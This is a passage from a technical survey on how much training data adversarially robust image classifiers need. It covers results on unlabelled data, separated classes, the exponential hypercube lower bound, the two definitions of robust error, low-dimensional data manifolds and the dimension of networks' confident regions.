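Eleven times as many images thus added about seven points of robust accuracy, and the first 100,000 extra images provided roughly half of that gain. The last row shows that more data does not help against attacks if the training method is not designed to produce a margin. Labels mattered much less than the number of images. Training with 8,000 labelled images plus the unlabelled ones beat robust training on all 50,000 labelled images. Certified accuracy from randomised smoothing also rose, by 3 to 5 points. Uesato and colleagues used the same source of extra images and obtained comparable results under attack.

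SVHN comes with 531,000 extra labelled images, so it can be used to test directly how much the labels contribute to robustness. Adversarial training on the 73,000 core images gave a robust accuracy of 75.3% at a radius of 4/255. Adding the extra images without their labels raised it to 86.0%, and adding them with their labels raised it to 86.4%, so nearly all the benefit came from the images themselves. This makes the need for more data easier to meet, because unlabelled images are easy to collect and an image generator can supply more, as in Hu and colleagues' LipNeXt experiments.

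### Classes with a gap between them

In the Gaussian model, the two classes overlap slightly, and an attack makes the overlap much larger. In the worked example above, an attack with ε = 0.5 raises the lowest possible error from about 10⁻⁵⁰ to about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴. In *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2021) note that earlier proofs that robustness requires more data rely on this difference. They ask whether robustness still requires more data when a perfectly robust classifier exists.

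They consider data that some linear classifier labels correctly under every perturbation of size r. The L2 margin is also at least a fixed fraction of the data's diameter. Under these conditions:

- The maximum-margin classifier has an expected ordinary error of at most a constant divided by n, independent of the dimension.
- For every learning algorithm and every n, some distribution of this kind gives an expected robust error of at least a constant times d/n.

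Reaching the same error can therefore take on the order of d times as many examples. This factor is larger than √d but far from exponential. The result holds for L2, L∞ and many other norms.

In the hard distributions, the gap between the classes is just wide enough for a flat boundary to stay r away from every input. Only one flat boundary is then perfectly robust, because even a small tilt brings it within r of some inputs. To find it, the learner needs examples from the facing edges of the two classes, and the number it needs grows with d. A classifier that only has to be accurate can use any boundary that fits between the classes.

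When the gap is wider than the attack requires, the factor of d can disappear. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use the same kind of perceptron as Charles and colleagues, which updates once per successful attack. For inputs of length at most 1, an L2 margin of 0.5 and an attack radius of 0.4, the earlier calculation gives at most 196 updates. The attack can therefore succeed on at most 1% of the examples in a single pass over 19,600 fresh ones. A classifier picked at random from the intermediate ones also has an expected robust error of at most 1%, in any number of dimensions.

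Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for the final classifier. Its error bound is proportional to 1/n and to the square of the ratio between the diameter of the perturbed data and the margin that remains after the attack. For L∞ attacks this ratio can grow with d, because changing every coordinate by r moves a point an L2 distance of r√d. The amount of data needed depends strongly on how much of the gap the attacker can close.

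### When more data makes a robust classifier worse

More examples can do harm if the attack radius is close to the distance between the classes. In *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020) studied two Gaussian clusters with a linear classifier whose weights may not exceed a fixed size. They replaced cross-entropy with a linear loss, which is minus the score for the right class.

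Robust training then has an exact solution. For each coordinate, the learner computes u, the average of the label times the input. If |u| is larger than ε, the weight takes the sign of u. If |u| is smaller than ε, the weight takes the opposite sign, because the attacker could more than reverse that coordinate's average contribution.

The table shows how likely a weight is to have the correct sign when each coordinate of the positive centre is μ = 1 and the noise level is σ = 2, the values in Min and colleagues' simulations.

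| Attack radius | 1 example | 4 | 25 | 100 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.5 | 68% | 78% | 90% | 99% | 100% |
| ε = 0.9 | 66% | 67% | 60% | 69% | 84% |
| ε = 1.2 | 63% | 57% | 31% | 16% | 2% |

With few examples, u is noisy and often exceeds 1.2 by luck. As n grows, u settles at its true value of 1. At ε = 1.2, that is below the attack radius, so the learner becomes increasingly likely to choose the wrong sign. At ε = 0.9, more data first helps slightly, then hurts, and finally helps again once u reliably stays between 0.9 and 1.1. When ε is small enough compared with μ, more data always helps. Min and colleagues prove that all three patterns occur, and that the range of n over which more data hurts becomes arbitrarily long as ε approaches μ from below.

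It is unreasonable to demand robustness at a radius above μ in this model, because the attacker can then move the centre of one class past the midpoint towards the other. The middle case is more troubling because a robust classifier can still exist. The linear loss is unusual, but Min and colleagues also saw test loss rise with more data in a support vector machine, a standard margin-based linear classifier, at ε = 0.7 and μ = 1.

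These results all concern the loss on unaltered inputs, so they describe how much robust training can reduce ordinary accuracy. But in Carmon and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, at a radius of 8/255, the extra images improved accuracy both on unaltered pictures and under attack.

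## A hypercube with one faint coordinate: where exponentially many examples are needed

In the previous section's lower bounds, robust learning needs at most about d times as many examples as ordinary learning, where d is the input dimension. A theorem by Prach and Lampert, posted in December 2024 and published in 2025, gives problems in which robust learning needs a number of examples exponential in d. Each of these problems has a perfectly robust classifier, and an accurate classifier is trivial to learn.

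Each of the first d − 1 coordinates of an input is +1 or −1, decided by a coin toss, so together they pick one corner of a (d − 1)-dimensional cube. A fixed labelling gives every corner a class, +1 or −1. The last coordinate is tiny and indicates the class. It could be +0.001 for the positive class and −0.001 for the negative one.

The labelling can be any assignment of classes to corners. A three-dimensional cube has eight corners, so it has 2⁸ = 256 possible labellings. The learner receives n random examples but not the labelling that produced them.

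### Proving the three parts

Every labelling has a perfectly robust classifier. It ignores the last coordinate, replaces each of the others with its sign, and looks up the class of the resulting corner. Taking signs undoes the attack, as it did with the two-valued pixels in the previous section, and here it works for any perturbation with an L2 length below 1.

An accurate classifier is just as simple. It outputs the sign of the last coordinate, which is always the right class. It is linear and works for every labelling, so learning it takes no examples. But its input margin is only 0.001.

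For the third part, suppose that an attacker sets the last coordinate to 0, which takes a perturbation of length 0.001. The classifier now has only the corner to go on. If that corner was among the training examples, the learner may have memorised its class. If not, the training data contain no information about it, because the labelling is arbitrary, and any answer is wrong half the time. Since n examples cover at most n of the 2^(d−1) corners, the robust error, averaged over all labellings, is at least

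½ × (1 − n/2^(d−1)) = ½ − n/2^d

Prach and Lampert set the dimension d by rounding log₂ n up to a whole number and adding 7. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and log₂ 50,000 is about 15.6, so d is 16 + 7 = 23. The cube then has 2²², or about 4.2 million, corners. The training examples cover at most 1.2% of them, and the robust error averages at least 49%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Nearly every labelling gives an error of at least 49%, because more than four million corners remain unseen and their classes are like separate coin tosses. So this average is not due to a few especially hard labellings.

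The best a learner can do is memorise the corners it has seen and guess the rest. The table shows the robust error this gives for d = 23. Random examples often repeat a corner, so 4.2 million examples do not cover all 4.2 million corners.

| Training examples | Corners seen | Lowest average robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1.2% | 49% |
| 1 million | 21% | 39% |
| 4.2 million | 63% | 18% |
| 16.4 million | 98% | 1% |

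Each extra coordinate doubles the number of corners, and therefore the number of examples needed for a given error. With 3,072 coordinates, reaching an error of 1% would take about 10^925 examples. Prach and Lampert add that using so many examples takes computation exponential in d, either in training or, for a nearest-neighbour classifier, at prediction time.

### A labelling without structure

The faint last coordinate makes ordinary learning easy. The attack makes that coordinate useless, so robust learning is as hard as ordinary learning would be without it. Prach and Lampert's proof resembles that of the "no free lunch" theorem, a standard result that no learner can do well on every possible labelling from limited data.

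The need for exponentially many examples therefore comes from allowing every labelling. If the learner knew that the class always equals one of the 22 large coordinates or its opposite, only 44 labellings would be possible. Each random example would rule out any given wrong labelling with a probability of at least one half, so after 20 examples the chance that any wrong labelling was left would be about 1 in 24,000. The learner would almost certainly have a perfectly robust classifier after 20 examples, whereas without this knowledge it has an imperfect one after 16 million.

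Photographs clearly have some structure of this kind. A photograph of a horse usually still shows a horse after a small part of it has changed, but under an arbitrary labelling, knowing a corner's class doesn't help predict its neighbours' classes. Prach and Lampert found faint directions in CIFAR-10 that help ordinary classifiers, but that alone doesn't make the rest of the task as hard as learning an arbitrary labelling.

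The theorem shows that even when a robust classifier exists (as it does for images, since people recognise them robustly) and networks easily learn to be accurate, they may not be able to learn to be robust from a similar amount of data.

### How many examples are always enough

Prach and Lampert also prove an upper limit. Suppose that all coordinates lie between 0 and 1, and that some classifier is correct on every input under all perturbations with an L∞ radius of δ. Then

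n = 37 × ⌈1/δ⌉^d

examples are enough for an average robust accuracy of at least 99% at half that radius, δ/2. The brackets mean that 1/δ is rounded up. The learner is a nearest-neighbour classifier, and the proof has four steps:

1. Two inputs from different classes are more than 2δ apart. Otherwise the point halfway between them would be within δ of both, and the robust classifier would have to give it two classes at once.
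2. Divide the cube into ⌈1/δ⌉^d equal boxes, whose sides are then no longer than δ. If the box that contains a test input also contains a training example, the two are at most δ apart and belong to the same class.
3. A perturbation smaller than δ/2 leaves the test input less than 3δ/2 from this example and more than 3δ/2 from every example of another class. The nearest neighbour therefore still has the right class.
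4. The chance that a test input falls into a particular box and finds no training example there is at most 1/(e·n), where e is about 2.718. Adding this up over all the boxes gives a total of at most 1/(37e), just under 1%.

For CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072 and δ = 8/255, 1/δ rounds up to 32. The formula gives 37 × 32^3,072, or about 10^4,625 examples, for robustness at a radius of 4/255.

This number of examples is enough, but the theorem does not show that it is necessary. The formula gives far too high a number even for the hypercube problem. When the hypercube's coordinates are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the robust classifier has a δ just below ½, so 1/δ rounds up to 3. For d = 23, the formula then gives about 3.5 trillion examples, whereas 16.4 million are enough to bring the error down to 1%.

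The formula is likely to be much further off for photographs, because it counts every box in the cube, and boxes that contain no photographs add nothing to the sum in the last step. If photographs occupied only a billion boxes, 37 billion examples would be enough.

The proof depends on the L∞ norm. If the robust classifier is only known to withstand L2 perturbations, Prach and Lampert say the number could be much larger, of order c^d × d^(d/2) for some constant c.

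### Earlier problems with a faint coordinate

Bubeck and colleagues had already added a coordinate of this kind to a different problem in 2018. Its two classes look like the same Gaussian cloud in d dimensions, except in a small set of hidden directions that separates them well. Even along these directions, the classes share the same mean, variance and many other statistics, so the directions are hard to find. The extra coordinate is 0 for one class and a small positive number for the other, so a linear classifier can easily tell them apart.

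Once an attack has erased the extra coordinate, a robust classifier has to use the hidden directions. A number of examples proportional to d contains enough information to find them, but the search may take too long. Bubeck and colleagues proved that any algorithm that learns only through statistical queries needs a number of queries exponential in a power of d. Each query returns the average of some function over the data, up to a small error. Most common learning algorithms, including stochastic gradient descent, can work this way. Bubeck and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples are more likely to come from limits on computation than from a lack of data.

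The two problems differ in how many possibilities the learner must tell apart. The number of possible sets of hidden directions is exponential in a power of d, while the hypercube has 2^(2^(d−1)) possible labellings, a number with more than a million digits when d = 23.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, used almost the same data as Prach and Lampert. Each input consists of random bits and a small coordinate that reveals the class, and the class is a function of the bits. If that function is random, every classifier that runs in less than exponential time in the number of bits has a robust error close to one half. This result concerns the complexity of the classifier, not the number of training examples, but the two are closely related in the hypercube problem. A random labelling of 4.2 million corners has no short description, so a robust classifier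 has to store nearly all the labels, and training it requires examples of nearly all the corners.

Nakkiran shows that the result doesn't require a single special coordinate, which may look artificial. In a second version of the data, the differences between pairs of numbers encode the class and the bits. Each number alone is evenly distributed between 0 and 1, so no coordinate stands out. The simple classifier even withstands random noise in this version. Nakkiran accepts that such a hard function is unlikely to occur in nature, and suggests that a more realistic one might be hard only for neural networks of a certain size.

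Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, adapted the idea to inputs made only of bits, where no coordinate can be faint. They copy each bit of an ordinary learning problem 2k + 1 times and add a bit that gives the class. An attacker who can flip k bits can flip the added bit but cannot change the majority among the copies of any original bit. Robust learning is therefore as hard as ordinary learning of the original problem. In constructions of this type, the faint or fragile feature lets ordinary learners avoid a hard problem that robust learners must solve. Depending on the problem, robust learning may need many examples, a long computation or a complex classifier.

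### Two definitions of a robust error

All the results with a faint coordinate use the corrupted-input (or constant-in-the-ball) definition, which compares the classifier's output at the perturbed input with the class of the *original* input. The error-region (or exact-in-the-ball) definition instead compares the output with the true class of the *perturbed* input.

The two agree if no allowed perturbation changes the true class. In *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019) consider this true for images when the perturbations are small enough.

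The data do not determine whether the true class of a point away from the hypercube's corners depends on its large coordinates or on its faint one. If it depends on the faint one, changing that coordinate from 0.001 to −0.001 also changes the true class. The simple linear classifier is then right everywhere, so it has no robust errors under the error-region definition. Prach and Lampert's theorem therefore relies on the corrupted-input definition.

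### Linear rules on Gaussian data

Under the error-region definition, even very simple rules can require a number of examples exponential in d. Diochnos and colleagues prove this for several kinds of concentrated data, including Gaussian inputs whose true class depends on which side of a flat boundary they are on. Their argument has three steps:

1. Choose two linear rules that disagree on only 1 in 100n inputs. With a probability of about 99%, none of the n training examples falls where they disagree, so the learner cannot tell which rule is the true one.
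2. Whichever classifier the learner chooses, it is wrong on at least half of the disputed inputs under one of the two rules. Its error rate is then at least 1 in 200n.
3. Because the data are concentrated, an error rate of this size puts errors close to most inputs.

The calculation for the two concentric spheres only assumed an error rate of 1/n. The first two steps here prove that a rate of this order is unavoidable for at least some linear rules. Diochnos and colleagues use a slightly different argument to extend the result to at least half of all linear rules whose boundary passes through the centre of the data.

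The table applies these steps to Gaussian inputs with d = 3,072. It shows how many examples the argument requires for at least half of the inputs to be a given L2 distance or more from every error. Distances are relative to the length of a typical input.

| Distance to the nearest error | Examples required by the argument |
|---|---|
| 1.8% | none |
| 5% | 2 |
| 10% | about 300,000 |
| 20% | about 10^26 |

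If the radius is any fixed percentage of the input's length, the number of training examples required is exponential in d. But the common L2 radius of 0.5 is about 1.8% of the length of a CIFAR-10 image. At that radius, the argument does not show that any training examples are needed, even if photographs were as concentrated as Gaussian data.

Diochnos and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work under the corrupted-input definition, which found only polynomial increases in the number of examples needed. They left open whether an exponential lower bound could also hold under that definition. Prach and Lampert's hypercube example shows that it can, but the example has to allow every labelling, whereas linear rules are a small, simple family.

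### Flipping more than log d bits

Gourdeau and colleagues also use the error-region definition for their main results, which concern inputs of d bits and an attacker who can flip up to ρ of them. If the data can follow any distribution, even one flip can make robust learning impossible. Suppose the first two bits are always equal in the data, and the true class is a copy of one of them. The two possible rules agree on every training example but disagree when either bit is flipped. Every classifier therefore has a robust error of at least one half under at least one of the rules, no matter how many examples it has learned from.

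They therefore turned to data in which every string of d bits is equally likely, and to monotone conjunctions, one of the simplest families of rules. Such a rule assigns class 1 if all the bits on a certain list are 1, and class 0 otherwise. Learning these rules in the ordinary sense takes a number of examples proportional to d.

Suppose two rules each depend on 20 bits, with no bits in common, and an attacker can flip 10 bits. A random input satisfies a given rule with probability 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. With 100,000 training examples, there is an 83% chance that none satisfies either rule. In that case, every example has class 0 under both rules, so the learner cannot tell the rules apart.

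But the attacker can easily reach inputs where the rules disagree. About 59% of random inputs already have at least 10 of the 20 bits on the second rule's list set to 1. The attacker can flip the remaining bits on the list, at most 10, which satisfies the second rule and almost never the first. No classifier can be right about such an input under both rules. If the two rules are equally likely to be the true one, the expected robust error is at least 24%. Yet a classifier that always outputs 0 has an ordinary error of only about one in a million.

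Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks*, turned this argument into a lower bound of 2^(κρ) examples, where κ can be any number below 2 if d is large enough. For κ = 1.7, the bound holds for six or more flips. It also applies to every family that contains the monotone conjunctions, such as linear classifiers.

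The bound is exponential in ρ, the number of flips. If ρ is a fixed multiple of log d, 2^(κρ) is a power of d. The 2019 paper proves that a polynomial number of examples is enough to learn monotone conjunctions in that case. This also holds for less evenly distributed data, as long as flipping one bit never changes an input's probability by more than a fixed factor. If ρ grows faster than log d, the number of examples needed grows faster than any power of d. In 2022, Gourdeau and colleagues showed that a polynomial number is also enough for decision lists, a richer family of if-then rules, when the attacker can flip log d bits.

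The table compares the lower bound for κ = 1.7 with the earlier one by Diochnos and colleagues, which is 2^(cρ²/d) for some constant c. For d = 3,072, log₂ d is about 12 and √d is about 55.

| Bits the attacker can flip | Examples needed, 2^(1.7ρ) | ρ²/d in the earlier bound |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | about 1,200 | 0.01 |
| 12 | about 1.4 million | 0.05 |
| 55 | about 10^28 | 1 |
| 307 | about 10^157 | 31 |

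The earlier bound becomes informative only above about √d flips. The newer one already exceeds a million examples at 12 flips, which is 0.4% of the bits. The log d threshold describes how the requirement grows as d increases, so for a fixed input size there is no sudden change at log d flips.

These numbers depend entirely on the error-region definition. In the example with 20-bit rules, a classifier that always outputs 0 never changes its answer under attack, so its robust error under the corrupted-input definition is about one in a million, and learning it takes no examples. Under the error-region definition, its robust error is 59%, because the attacker can change the *true* class of that many inputs to 1 while the classifier still outputs 0. The lower bound is therefore weak evidence about attacks that leave the subject of a photograph recognisable.

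Whether robust learning needs exponentially many examples also depends on how the learner gets its data. Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, shows that monotone conjunctions still need exponentially many even if the learner can ask for the true class of inputs near its training examples. With a more powerful kind of query, the learner can ask whether a classifier is right everywhere within ρ flips of a training example and, if it is not, receive an input where it is wrong. This makes robust learning possible for some families of rules without any assumption about the distribution of the data.

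If the learner can ask for the class of any input, monotone conjunctions become easy to learn exactly. The learner starts with a string of all ones, which always has class 1, and asks how the class changes when each bit alone is set to 0. A bit is on the rule's list exactly when changing it changes the class, so d questions are enough.

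## Low-dimensional data in a high-dimensional input space

The hypercube problem needs exponentially many examples because its inputs occupy every corner of a high-dimensional cube. Photographs occupy a far smaller part of their space. If the pictures in a CIFAR-10 class vary in about k = 20 directions out of d = 3,072, the training images hardly differ in the other d − k directions, of which there are more than 3,000. This number is called the codimension. An attacker can change an image along all of these directions, but the training data contain little information about how the classifier should respond to such changes.

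Suppose the top left pixel is black, with the value 0, in every training image. A network's first layer multiplies this pixel by a weight, and gradient descent changes the weight in proportion to the pixel's value. Since the pixel is always 0, the weight never changes from its random starting value. It has no effect on the score of any training image, but an attacker can change the score by brightening the pixel. The effect of one such weight is tiny, but the effects of thousands can add up, as they did in the linear classifier on 3,072 pixels.

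### Weights that training never changes

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, analyse the case where all inputs lie in a k-dimensional linear subspace, such as a plane through the origin of three-dimensional space. Rotating the axes gives the black pixel example, but with d − k coordinates that are always 0. The network has two layers of weights. Training changes only the first layer, whose weights start as Gaussian noise with the usual variance of 1/d.

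The first theorem concerns the slope of the score at right angles to the subspace. At any given point of the subspace, this slope is very likely at least

√(a(d − k) / (2d))

where a is the share of neurons that are active at that point. Melamed and colleagues calculate that 216 directions hold 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10. With k = 216 and half of the neurons active, the slope is at least 0.48. The score of the examples nearest the boundary, by contrast, grows very slowly once the network gets all the training data right, because the loss then has almost no gradient left. As d increases, the score divided by the slope becomes tiny compared with the length of the input.

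A steep slope at one point does not prove that the boundary is near, so a second theorem constructs a perturbation. For an input with a positive score, its direction is the sum of the untrained parts of the weight vectors of all neurons that lower the score, minus the sum of those parts for all neurons that raise it. Moving the input in this direction increases the input to the neurons that lower the score and decreases the input to those that raise it. The same direction works for every input with a positive score, and the opposite direction works for every input with a negative score.

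The theorem describes how things change as d grows, and it is too weak to explain adversarial examples on CIFAR-10:

- The perturbation has a length of at most 8√2 × |f(x)| × √(d/(d − k)) / b, where b is the share of neurons that are active and push towards the other class. With b at one quarter, this is about 47 times the score. Even for a score of 1, the limit exceeds the length of a typical CIFAR-10 image, which is about 28.
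- The codimension must be at least 32(m − 1) ln(m²d) for a network with m neurons. When d is 3,072, this allows at most eight neurons. Melamed and colleagues attribute the condition to their method of proof.

But the mechanism is directly relevant to the question of data, because neither theorem limits the number of training examples, and adding examples from the same subspace leaves the untrained weights unchanged. The earlier theorem by Vardi and colleagues covered only a limited number of nearly orthogonal examples and perturbations of those examples, whereas this one covers every point of the subspace.

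Melamed and colleagues propose two remedies that need no extra data. One is to start from smaller random weights. Cutting their standard deviation from 1/√d to 1/(d√2) very likely keeps the slope off the subspace below 1/√d, or 0.018 for CIFAR-10. The other is L2 regularisation, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. With a step size of 0.1 and a regularisation strength of 0.001, about 44,000 steps bring the slope below the same limit.

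They tested smaller starting weights on a three-layer network, using points from a 28-dimensional sphere in a 784-dimensional space and MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions. Smaller starting weights increased the distance to the boundary, both for attacks that left the subspace and for unrestricted attacks, but barely changed it for attacks within the subspace. Plots of two tiny datasets show that regularisation similarly moves the boundary away from the data.

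These remedies therefore address only the directions in which the data do not vary. Other adversarial examples lie among the data, as on the two concentric spheres. Salvatore and colleagues cite work by Stutz and others that also found adversarial examples among the data. Photographs also do not lie exactly in a subspace. The last 5% of CIFAR-10's variance is spread over more than 2,800 directions, so training changes the weights slightly in those directions.

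### Balls around the training examples

Adversarial training does penalize errors off the surface on which the data lie, but only near the training examples. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) ask how many examples it needs to produce a robust classifier. They assume that each class lies on its own k-dimensional surface, which may be curved. A classifier is robust at radius ε if it is correct everywhere within ε of these surfaces. This region has as many dimensions as the input space, just as a tube around a one-dimensional wire is three-dimensional.

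Let h be half the smallest distance between two classes, which is the widest margin that any classifier can guarantee. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compare a nearest-neighbour classifier with an idealised adversarially trained learner, which gives the right answer within h of each training example and may give any answer elsewhere. They prove that, for some data, the idealised learner needs more examples than the nearest-neighbour classifier to reach the same robustness, by a factor exponential in the data's intrinsic dimension, k.

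Their example has two flat, parallel sheets at a distance of 2, so h is 1. With an attack radius of 0.5, the hardest input for either method is one that the attacker has moved 0.5 towards the other sheet from a point far from any training example. If the nearest example is δ from that point along the sheet, it is √(0.25 + δ²) from the perturbed input, by Pythagoras' theorem.

The idealised learner needs this distance to be at most 1, so δ can be at most 0.87. The nearest-neighbour classifier only needs it to be less than 1.5, the distance to the other sheet, so δ can be up to 1.41. Its examples can therefore be 1.63 times as far apart in every direction, which reduces the number it needs by a factor of 1.63^k. The table shows the numbers of examples needed if each sheet is 20 wide in every direction and the examples form a regular grid.

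| k | Nearest neighbour, per sheet | Idealised adversarial training, per sheet | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 267 | 2.7 |
| 5 | about 1 million | about 11 million | 12 |
| 10 | 3 × 10^13 | 4 × 10^15 | 135 |
| 20 | 10^30 | 2 × 10^34 | 18,000 |

The input dimension d does not appear in this calculation. Both methods need a number of examples exponential in k, and the theorem concerns only the ratio between the two numbers. Neither number is a lower bound for all learners, because a learner that knew the sheets were flat and parallel could find the first sheet from k + 1 examples and the distance to the second from one more. With k = 20, it would have the best possible boundary after 22 examples.

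The idealised learner also makes real adversarial training look worse than it is. A network trained on perturbed images does not give arbitrary answers as soon as an input leaves the balls around its examples, and much of its success depends on how it behaves between those balls.

### Why the balls cover so little

The codimension matters when the balls are no wider than the tube. In high codimension, nearly all of the tube's volume is close to its outer edge. A ball of the same radius, centred on the sheet, reaches that edge only in directions exactly perpendicular to the sheet, so it misses most of the tube's volume around it. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that the share of the tube a fixed number of balls can cover tends to zero as the codimension grows.

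Balls of radius 1 around a grid of 225 examples can cover a two-dimensional sheet that is 20 wide and 20 long. If the sheet lies in a space of 3,072 dimensions, however, the formula implies that those balls cover at most 0.12% of the tube of radius 1 around it. Covering the whole tube takes at least 196,000 balls. For a k-dimensional sheet in d dimensions, this lower bound grows in proportion to (d − k)^(k/2), which is exponential in k but only polynomial in d when k is fixed.

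Training with a larger radius than the attacker's removes this dependence on d. In the table above, the balls have a radius of 1 and the tube a radius of 0.5, so the same examples are enough at any codimension. This works only if the classes are far enough apart for the larger balls to fit between them.

### When nearest neighbours are robust

For surfaces of any shape, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell give a sampling condition under which the nearest-neighbour classifier is correct under every perturbation of size ε. Every point of a class's surface must have a training example of that class within

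δ ≤ 2(h − ε)

A perturbed input is at most ε + δ from the nearest example of its own class and at least 2h − ε from every example of another class. The condition ensures that the first distance does not exceed the second. With h = 1 and ε = 0.5, the condition requires an example within 1 of every point. Flat sheets need fewer examples, as the worked example showed, because the perturbation is at right angles to the sheet.

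The condition contains neither d nor k, but the number of examples needed to meet it grows exponentially with k. This helps explain why nearest neighbours failed on the two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. Each sphere is a 499-dimensional surface, so no realistic training set comes close to covering it.

In their experiments, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell kept the surfaces simple and changed only the codimension. They first trained ordinary networks on two concentric circles, with 1,000 examples on each. The networks became steadily less robust as the codimension rose, even though the examples densely covered the circles.

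They then used adversarial training on two flat sheets like those above, with k = 2 and a training radius of 1. With 450 examples in total, attacks still succeeded at radii below 1, and higher codimension made them easier. Increasing the training set to 1,682 and then 6,498 examples helped, mostly at low codimension. Even with 6,498 examples, the network was less robust than a nearest-neighbour classifier with 450.

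Another experiment measured the angle between adversarial perturbations on the circles and the directions perpendicular to the curve. Nearly all perturbations appear to point off the curve at every codimension, as almost any direction does in high dimension. The last column gives the share expected for random directions.

| Codimension | Perturbations within 10° of perpendicular | Random directions within 10° |
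|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

The attack clearly prefers perpendicular directions when the codimension is 1 or 10. At 500, the result is no evidence of such a preference.

The comparison with nearest neighbours on MNIST also has a weak point, because the attack targeted the network. At an L∞ radius of 0.5, the nearest-neighbour classifier kept 78% accuracy on images that reduced an adversarially trained network to 0%. When Khoury and Hadfield-Menell designed an attack for the nearest-neighbour classifier, it succeeded, though some of the resulting digits began to look like the class the classifier assigned them.

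### Larger networks, but not necessarily more examples

Low-dimensional data also affect how large a robust network has to be. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) starts by showing that the number of parameters a ReLU network needs for a low robust error on new inputs can be exponential in the input dimension d, even if a flat boundary separates the two classes. The data closely resemble Prach and Lampert's hypercube, with a grid of points instead of the corners, so a robust network again has to store an arbitrary labelling.

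Li and colleagues prove that when the data lie on a k-dimensional surface that meets some technical conditions, a number of parameters exponential in k log d is enough. They also prove that the number must sometimes be exponential in k, so low-dimensional data reduce the problem without removing it.

For CIFAR-10, the two bounds are too far apart to be informative. Suppose that k is 20 and the classes are 16/255 apart in L∞, the smallest gap that allows robustness at 8/255. If the unstated constants equal 1, the lower bound is about 12 parameters, while the upper bound, for robustness at half that radius, has more than 500 digits. The upper bound also covers only perturbations that stay on the surface, so it leaves out the directions that Melamed and colleagues, and Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, consider most dangerous.

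A lower bound on network size means that no smaller network can represent a robust classifier, even if someone sets its weights by hand. It does not determine how many training examples are needed to learn one. If we knew the labels of the hypercube's 4.2 million corners in advance, a robust classifier would still have to store them, but learning it would take no examples. In practice, large networks also do not need as many examples as they have parameters. Hu and colleagues trained their LipNeXt network, which has 256 million parameters, on 50,000 images.

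### The inputs a network is confident about

The dimension of the data is the same for every classifier, so it cannot explain why some networks are more robust than others. In the preprint that supplied the estimates of 10 and 20 dimensions for natural images (revised in March 2026), Salvatore and colleagues instead measure the dimension of a set that depends on the network. For a given class, this set contains every possible input to which the network assigns that class with a probability above 0.9. They call it a perceptual manifold, but "confident region" is a plainer name.

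Nobody can list all the images in such a region, so Salvatore and colleagues sample it as follows:

1. Start with an image of pure noise, in which each colour value is a random number between 0 and 1.
2. Change the image slightly in the direction that most increases the probability of the class, and pull any value outside the range back to 0 or 1.
3. Repeat the second step until the probability exceeds 0.9.

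From up to a million such samples, they estimate the dimension in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ of the samples along their principal directions:

participation ratio = (λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²)

If ten directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 10. If one direction has a variance of 100 and 99 others each have a variance of 1, the ratio is only about 4, because a single direction dominates.

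The two-nearest-neighbour method estimates the dimension of data from the distances between each sample and its closest and second-closest neighbours. On a k-dimensional surface, the second distance is at least 10% longer than the first with probability 1.1^(−k), which is 39% for 10 dimensions and 15% for 20. The dimension can therefore be estimated from the spread of the ratios between the two distances. When the dimension is high, a million samples are far too few, and the method gives only a lower bound.

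| Images with 3,072 colour values | Participation ratio | Two nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Standard network, robust accuracy 0% | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Most robust networks | about 250 | at least 150 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a cat" | 2,650 | at least 412 |

CLIP is a network trained to match images with written descriptions instead of fixed classes. At its normal input size of 150,528 colour values, its regions had a participation ratio above 135,000, compared with about 20 for natural images. A meaningless string of letters produced a region of about the same dimension as "a photo of a bedroom", and samples from both looked like noise.

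Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional class regions, although nobody had trained them to reduce this dimension. The same pattern appeared on ImageNet. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that a network's region for "cat" fills so much of the input space that every other image is close to it. They argue that adversarial examples will persist until these regions become about as low-dimensional as natural images.

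### How dimension affects distance

To connect dimension with distance, Salvatore and colleagues replace the confident region with an ellipsoid of dimension m at a random position in the cube of possible images. The expected squared L2 distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

(d − m)/6 + max(0, √(m/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's half-widths. The average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1 is 1/6, so each of the d − m directions in which the ellipsoid has no width adds 1/6. The second term is the distance by which the random image lies beyond the ellipsoid's edge in the other m directions.

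Salvatore and colleagues chose half-widths between 6 and 30, which makes R about 19.3. The formula then gives these distances:

| Dimension of the ellipsoid, m | Expected distance |
|---|---|
| 20 | 22.6 |
| 250 | 21.7 |
| 3,072 | 3.3 |

The last value is too low because the formula treats the ellipsoid as a sphere. In their simulation, the squared distance was about 50, so the distance was about 7. Two random images are 22.6 apart, so a typical image is much closer to a full-dimensional region than to another image.

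But this model doesn't explain why the best networks still fail. Reducing the dimension from 250 to 20 increases the distance by only 4%, even though the networks at 250 are still far from robust. The largest perturbation allowed at an L∞ radius of 8/255 has an L2 length of 1.74, and even a distance of 3.3 is nearly twice that.

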